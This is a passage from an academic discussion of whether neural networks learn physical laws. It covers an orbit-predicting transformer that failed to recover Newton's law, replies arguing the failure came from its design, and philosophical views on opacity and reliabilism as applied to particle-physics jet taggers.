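A more direct test would change the network's internal numbers in the way the probe associates with a higher mass, and change nothing else. If the network uses the mass, its score should change as it does for a heavier jet.

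### A transformer that predicts orbits

Physicists cannot easily say exactly what a jet tagger should have learned, because no one has a complete formula for the ideal score. They do know the law that governs planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler discovered in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

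In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. The transformer was a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series, rather than a classifier. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into a sequence of symbols.

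The network predicted orbits very well. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. But the simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network that could only continue ellipses would have done just as well as one that calculated forces.

Vafa and colleagues therefore retrained the network on new tasks where knowing Newton's law would help. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a network adopts shows what its earlier training prepared it to learn.

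The researchers first created 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. Newton's mechanics predicts the motion from these quantities alone. If the network had learned to rely on them, it should have given similar answers for orbits in which they were similar. It often did not, and it also often gave similar answers for very different orbits.

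They then retrained it to predict the force itself. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

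| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left[\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right]\Big/\left(\frac{1}{r}+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But one retrained network made all the predictions, and the samples were random points from the same test set. It seems more likely that no short formula fitted the predictions well, and the program found a different poor fit each time. In either case, the network was not following Newton's law.

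To check that the test could succeed, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler method, which predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar points in the training data. The program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

The simple method used as a control contains only a table of examples and a rule for looking up similar ones, with no law of force. Finding the correct formula in a model's predictions therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

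Part of the original task was impossible because a planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly solved this by supplying two force values from each test system. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' motion. That version did no better, and the program found the formula m₁/eʳ.

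Another of their experiments suggests what the network may have learned instead. They trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which the networks did almost perfectly. When they retrained the networks to reproduce the board, the networks' boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. The networks had apparently learned little more about the board than they needed to predict legal moves. Similarly, a network needs only an ellipse to predict an orbit.

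### Replies to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from the network's design. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random code, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It had learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read a coordinate from its code, R² was 0.86. A network with a poor map of space can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

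They trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs so the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. Then they varied how many earlier positions each network could use.

| Earlier positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so anyone who chose the network with the smallest prediction error would have chosen the one that represented the force less well.

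A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}+\mathbf a_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

where **a**ᵢ is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to supply something equivalent to the acceleration.

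But the same equation makes the probe result less impressive. Solving it for **a**ᵢ gives a weighted sum of the network's two input positions and the position it predicts. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so it could approximate the components of the force in any network that keeps its inputs and predicts well, even if the network never calculates a force as a separate step.

The task was also easier than the original. Liu and colleagues used the same central mass for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the next one.

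The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could apply it to a new task. A network might contain the information but fail to use it after retraining. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to a new task can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, failure after retraining does not prove that the physics was missing beforehand.

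### Concepts that physicists may not have

Boge and de Regt discuss whether a network can acquire a concept that nobody taught it. In one of their examples, Iten and colleagues trained a network whose middle layer held only a few numbers, so the network had to summarise its inputs. When it learned to predict a pendulum's motion, those numbers corresponded to the two constants in the pendulum's equation. When it learned to predict the positions of planets as seen from Earth, they corresponded to angles measured around the Sun.

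Physicists already had these concepts, but a network might also succeed by using features people do not recognise. Boge and de Regt cite Ilyas and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on pictures whose only useful patterns were fragile ones that a little noise could destroy. The classifiers still worked well on ordinary pictures, so fragile patterns can be predictive even if people do not notice them.

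Boge and de Regt worry that physicists could make a discovery this way without understanding it. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need theories and models, which depend on concepts. Boge has argued elsewhere that networks only imitate having concepts, which would make the problem worse.

Neither the jet tagger nor the orbit predictor clearly learned a foreign concept. Faucett and colleagues used the jet tagger to find a quantity that physicists had overlooked, but they could write it in one line and explain why it might help. The orbit predictor of Vafa and colleagues lacked a concept that physicists have had for centuries. Its strange formulas change with each random sample, so they are not useful features, even if they look foreign.

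This is only weak evidence that foreign concepts are rare, because the methods could find only what researchers had listed in advance. Faucett and colleagues searched a set of quantities that physicists had defined, and every linear probe needs a known target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a similar one for their test. A foreign concept would appear only as an unexplained result, such as part of the 2.9% of pairs on which the two W taggers disagreed.

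A network can make good predictions without helping physicists understand them, even if it uses no foreign concepts. Someone who had only the orbit predictor would know where a planet was going but not why. With only the image network, physicists would have had a slightly better tagger. The search allowed them to study why the pattern of energetic particles in at least three directions helps to identify a W boson.

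### When opacity matters

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists often don't need to understand a network to use it well. In Duede's view, opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding that needs justification, but not when the output only suggests an idea that they then justify in another way.

Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how much each input affected the network's error and found that three mattered far more than the others. This helped them formulate a conjecture, which they refined and then proved with a proof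 that does not depend on the network.

The work of Faucett and colleagues fits this pattern. The image network led them to a new quantity, and they confirmed that it was useful by training a separate classifier that used it. If the orbit predictor had produced a plausible law of force, physicists could likewise have tested that law against observations without knowing how the network arrived at it. An anomaly search also fits if physicists confirm any excess using data they have set aside.

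A tagger used in a measurement is different because its scores directly affect the published number. Duede holds that scientists will usually need to understand the network's logic in such cases. Good performance on test data gives reason to trust its outputs, but Duede thinks most disciplines require more.

Particle physicists can sometimes justify a result that depends on a classifier without explaining the classifier's scores. ATLAS, for example, can use its tagger's scale factors to justify a count of bottom jets, as long as the new jets resemble the ones used to measure those factors.

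### How far a good record extends

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, supports this practice. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person cannot explain the process. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing much about the retina. A reliabilist can likewise trust a tagger with a good record even if nobody can interpret it.

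Critics ask which cases should count toward a network's record. The orbit predictor predicts positions very well but forces poorly. A W tagger that relied on the angle between two quarks would do very well at 600 GeV but terribly at 1,200 GeV.

A reliabilist can answer that physicists should keep a separate record for each kind of event, as they already do with scale factors. But for a particle nobody has observed, they have to decide which existing record applies, and they need some idea of what the network responds to in order to decide.

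Even a perfect test record may not show what a network has learned. Suppose one network continues ellipses and another calculates the gravitational pull of every body on every other. Both could be right every time on the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated. If a second planet were heavy enough to disturb the first, the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse, and only the network that calculates the pulls would remain accurate. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must capture the mechanism to work far outside its training data, but their probes did not test this.

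Physicists can test such explanations without looking inside the network by choosing events for which the explanations predict different scores. For the W tagger, they could simulate jets at 1,200 GeV and vary the mass and the angle separately. If the score changes with the angle, the tagger's performance at 600 GeV does not carry over to higher momenta. If it changes with the mass, they have reason to expect similar performance at higher momenta, although the tagger may still depend on some other property that changes with momentum.
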